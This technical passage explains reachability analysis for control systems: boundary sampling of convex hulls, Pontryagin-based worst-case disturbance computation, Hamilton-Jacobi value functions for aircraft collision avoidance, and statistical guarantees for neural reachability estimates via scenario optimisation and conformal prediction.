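The cart calculation samples only the perimeter of the initial set. *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set* (Lew, Bonalli and colleagues, 2023) explains when this is justified. Suppose the map f from starting states to final states is open, meaning that it sends every open region to an open region. A starting state in the interior of the initial set has a small ball of other starting states around it. The map sends that ball to an open region around the final state, so the final state is in the interior of the reachable set. Final states on the boundary of the reachable set can therefore come only from starting states on the boundary of the initial set.

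A smooth function is an open map if it is a submersion, meaning that at every input, small changes in the input can move the output in any direction. A smooth differential equation without disturbances satisfies this condition because its trajectories never merge.

Sampling only the boundary of the initial set can fail when a controller holds its action between readings. Suppose x' = u, and the controller reads x once per time unit and holds u = x² − x until the next reading. The next state is then x + u = x². If x starts between −1 and 1, the next state can be anything from 0 to 1, but both boundary points lead to 1, so sampling only the boundary would miss almost the entire reachable set, however many runs the engineer made.

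When the condition holds, the runs need to cover only the boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the full set. The illustrative Lipschitz proof for a six-dimensional cube needed 594⁶ runs. The cube has 12 faces, so covering its boundary at the same spacing takes about 12 × 594⁵ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁴ runs. This is 50 times fewer but would still take 28,000 years at a millisecond per run.

Smoothness can reduce the number further. Suppose every boundary point is within δ of a sample. The Lipschitz argument bounds the hull's error by Lδ. Lew and colleagues prove the bound

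½ (L/r + H) δ²

where H is a Lipschitz constant for the derivative of f, and r is the radius of a ball that can roll along the boundary of the input set, both inside and outside, and touch every point. For example, take 32 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and let f leave every point unchanged. Then L = 1, H = 0, r = 1 and δ = 0.098. The first bound is 0.098 and the second is 0.0048, which is exactly the distance by which the 32-sided polygon falls short of the circle.

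The better bound does not apply directly to a box, whose corners make r zero, so an engineer would first have to enclose the box in a rounded set. It does not apply to ReLU networks either, because their slope jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off.

### Disturbances and an equation started on a sphere

Random sampling works badly when a disturbance can change at every moment. Suppose the frictionless oscillator starts anywhere in a disc of states of radius 1, and a disturbance of size up to 0.1 can push the state in any direction. Over one revolution, a disturbance that always pushes outwards moves the state 0.1 × 2π = 0.63 further from the disc's centre. If the disturbance is instead drawn at random in each of 100 equal steps, the pushes mostly cancel, and their total effect in any direction has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The worst case is then 20 standard deviations away,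 or 200 with 10,000 steps, so even billions of random runs would not come close to it.

Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, compute the worst disturbances instead of waiting to draw them. Every corner or curved edge of the hull is the farthest reachable state in some direction. A classic result in optimal control, the Pontryagin maximum principle, describes the disturbance that leads there. It introduces a second vector p(t), which gives the direction in which a push at time t has the most effect on the final distance. For a system x' = f(x) + w, the two vectors obey

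x' = f(x) + w,  p' = −J(x)ᵀ p

where J is the Jacobian of f and w is always the permitted disturbance that extends farthest in the direction p.

Normally, an engineer would choose the final direction and then search for the initial p that leads to it, which is a hard problem. Lew and colleagues avoid the search by choosing the initial direction and simulating forwards:

1. Choose a direction d on the unit sphere.
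2. Start x at the point of the initial set that is farthest in the direction d, and set p = d.
3. Simulate both equations to the end.
4. Repeat for other directions, and take the convex hull of the final states.

Using every direction on the sphere provably gives exactly the convex hull of the reachable set. For the oscillator, p rotates with the state, so the disturbance always pushes outwards. After one revolution, the final state lies in the direction in which the calculation started, 1 + 0.63 = 1.63 from the disc's centre. Using every starting direction therefore gives the exact reachable disc.

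With n state variables, the sphere has n − 1 dimensions, however often the disturbance can change. A finite set of directions leaves gaps, and a bound proportional to δ² gives the padding needed to cover them. If the engineer has valid constants for that bound and spaces the directions evenly, the padded hull is certain to contain the entire reachable set. But the number of directions needed grows exponentially with n, and the hull also fills in any dents in the true set.

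The theorem assumes smooth dynamics, disturbances that can push the state in every direction, and disturbance and initial sets with curved boundaries. Lew and colleagues extend it to box-shaped sets by enclosing them in rounded shapes, and to systems whose disturbances act in only some directions by adding small artificial disturbances. Both changes enlarge the reachable set, but the engineer can make the increase arbitrarily small.

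They compared three methods on a rotating spacecraft with disturbances. A method that linearises the dynamics and bounds the error with a Lipschitz constant took 35 microseconds but gave much larger sets. Random sampling took 150 microseconds and missed a significant part of the reachable set. The new method took 350 microseconds and avoided both problems. A controller based on the new method used 50 directions, replanned about 20 times a second, and kept the spacecraft within its limits on rotation speed and torque in all 100 test runs.

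### A value function for two aircraft

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also looks for worst-case disturbances, but it lets the controller respond to them. It can identify the states from which a pilot can avoid a collision, whatever the other pilot does. In the backward analysis of ACAS Xu, by contrast, the intruder flew straight and the controller was fixed.

Two aircraft at the same altitude have six state variables, a position and a heading for each. Only their relative motion matters for a collision, so three are enough. Let x₁ be the distance by which the intruder is ahead of the ownship, x₂ its distance to the left, and x₃ its heading relative to the ownship's. If both fly at speed v, with turn rates u for the ownship and d for the intruder,

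x₁' = −v + v cos x₃ + u x₂
x₂' = v sin x₃ − u x₁
x₃' = d − u

A collision occurs if the aircraft come within a distance R of each other. Let l(x) = √(x₁² + x₂²) − R, which is negative during a collision. The value function V(x, t) is the lowest value l reaches between time t and the horizon T when the ownship maximizes that value and the intruder minimizes it. The ownship can prevent a collision if V is positive, and the intruder can force one if V is negative.

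As a simpler example, suppose two aircraft can move only vertically, the ownship at up to 20 feet per second and the intruder at up to 25. They must stay 100 feet apart for ten seconds. If the ownship flies away at full speed, the intruder can close the gap by at most 5 feet per second, or 50 feet in total. For a starting gap of z feet, where z is at least 50, the value is V = z − 150, so the ownship is safe if the gap starts above 150 feet.

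For the turning aircraft, a computer works backwards from the horizon, where V = l. For a short time step h,

V(x, t) ≈ min { l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x + f(x, u, d)h, t + h) }

The first term accounts for a collision now and the second for one later. As h shrinks to zero, this rule becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Its solution also provides the ownship's strategy. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the slopes of V along the three coordinates, the ownship's turn rate contributes

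u (p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃)

to the change in V. The best choice is to turn as sharply as possible, in the direction that makes this product positive.

The usual method stores V on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, three state variables need 10⁶ points, which take 4 megabytes at four bytes per value. Six variables need 10¹² points, or 4 terabytes, and the twelve-variable quadrotor would need 10²⁴ points. Lew and Pavone report that even methods that start from an earlier solution take a few seconds for a linear system with three variables and more than an hour for a quadrotor with ten.

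They also point out that the method cannot directly handle an unknown constant, such as a payload's mass, because the backward calculation lets the opponent choose a new value at every step. Suppose each step multiplies x by an unknown constant that is either 1 or 2, and x starts at 1. After two steps x must be 1 or 4, but a step-by-step calculation also allows 2. Adding the constant as another state variable solves this but makes the grid 100 times larger.

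### Learning the value function

In *DeepReach* (2021), Bansal and Tomlin replaced the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. They trained it by picking random states and times, measuring how far the network was from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at each one, and adjusting the weights to reduce that discrepancy. They applied it to a collision problem with three vehicles and nine state variables, for which a grid would need 10¹⁸ points.

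The network satisfies the equation only approximately, and a low average error during training does not limit the error at any particular state. The network may therefore give a positive value to a state from which a collision is unavoidable. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2024) uses simulations to bound how often this happens.

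In its simplest form, the check draws N random states from the set that the network labels safe, simulates each one under the network's own control strategy, and counts the k runs that fail. With a confidence of 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the labelled set fails, if

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures when the true failure rate is exactly ε. For k = 0 it is (1 − ε)^N, the formula behind the rule of three.

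If ε and β are both 0.001, the guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.1% of starting states violate the requirement. This takes 6,905 runs if none fails, about 9,230 if one fails, and about 24,130 if ten fail. With no failures, reducing β to one in a billion only triples the number of runs, to about 20,700, while reducing ε tenfold instead multiplies the original number by ten.

Allowing a few failures matters because a learned function will almost inevitably make some errors. If the threshold for "safe" had to be raised until every failing sample was excluded, one bad state could remove a large region that was mostly safe. Lin and Bansal's method lets the user accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for a larger safe region. They demonstrated this on collision avoidance with several vehicles and on a rocket landing with no-go zones.

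### Choosing a margin from the same samples

An engineer often wants to use the samples to choose the safety margin as well as to test it. Scenario optimisation allows this by choosing a few numbers that satisfy all N sampled constraints, then bounding how often a new sample would violate them. For example, the engineer can compare the network's value with the simulated result at N random states and take the largest overestimate as the margin. The probability that more than a fraction ε of all states have a larger overestimate is at most (1 − ε)^N. The engineer can therefore choose one number from the data with no more runs than a fixed claim would need.

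Fitting a shape with more adjustable parameters requires more runs. Lew and colleagues mention earlier work by Devonport and Arcak that used scenario optimisation to fit boxes and ellipsoids around random final states. A box in twelve dimensions has 24 adjustable sides. For 99.9% confidence that the smallest box around the samples misses at most 0.1% of new runs, the standard bound requires about 42,000 runs. This method needs no Lipschitz constant, but unlike the padded hull, the box is not intended to contain every reachable state.

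Conformal prediction, a common method in machine learning, sets the margin in a similar way. It sorts the errors from N calibration samples and uses one of the largest as the margin. If the margin is the largest error, the error on a new sample exceeds it with a probability of at most 1/(N + 1). With 999 samples, this bound is 0.1%.

This 0.1% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. For the set actually drawn, the chance that the error rate is at most 0.1% is only 1 − 0.999⁹⁹⁹ = 63%. Reaching 99.9% confidence takes 6,905 samples, as before. Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction, the common form that keeps calibration samples separate from training data, reduces to a scenario problem.

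In 2025, researchers tried to improve both the learned function and its guarantee. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal) uses trajectories from a planning algorithm to guide training, and tests the approach on systems with up to 40 state variables. *Certified Approximate Reachability* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues) uses an automated logic solver to bound the network's error in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation across the whole region of interest. When the solver finds a state that breaks the bound, the method adds it to the training data. This approach restores a guarantee for every state, but the solver has to analyze the entire network.

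### What a 0.1% violation rate allows

A violation rate of 0.1% can correspond to a large unsafe region. In the quadrotor's six-dimensional initial set, a cube that spans 32% of the range in each dimension holds 0.1% of the volume. Every start in that cube could fail, and the statement would still be true. In a nine-dimensional set, the cube could span 46% of each range. The statement does rule out a failing share above 0.1%, with a one-in-a-thousand risk that the sample was misleading, but only for starts drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

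The padded hull's 99.99% guarantee is much stronger, because if its assumptions hold and the batch of samples is good, no starting state leads outside the hull. It requires a valid Lipschitz constant and a number of runs that grows quickly with the dimension.

Researchers who favour sampling argue that set propagation often gives no useful answer. Lew and colleagues describe verification over long horizons as an open challenge even for small networks. They recommend ε-RandUP for controllers whose models change during operation, because it needs no lengthy preparation, and as a baseline for systems that no other method can analyse. Without a known Lipschitz constant, however, they can guarantee only that the estimate eventually converges.

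People who insist on proof are concerned with attackers and large fleets, where a single unsafe starting state can be enough to cause a serious failure. Sampling takes a long time at that standard. To bound the failure rate at one in a billion with 99.9% confidence, an engineer needs 6.9 billion runs without a failure, which take 80 days at a millisecond each.
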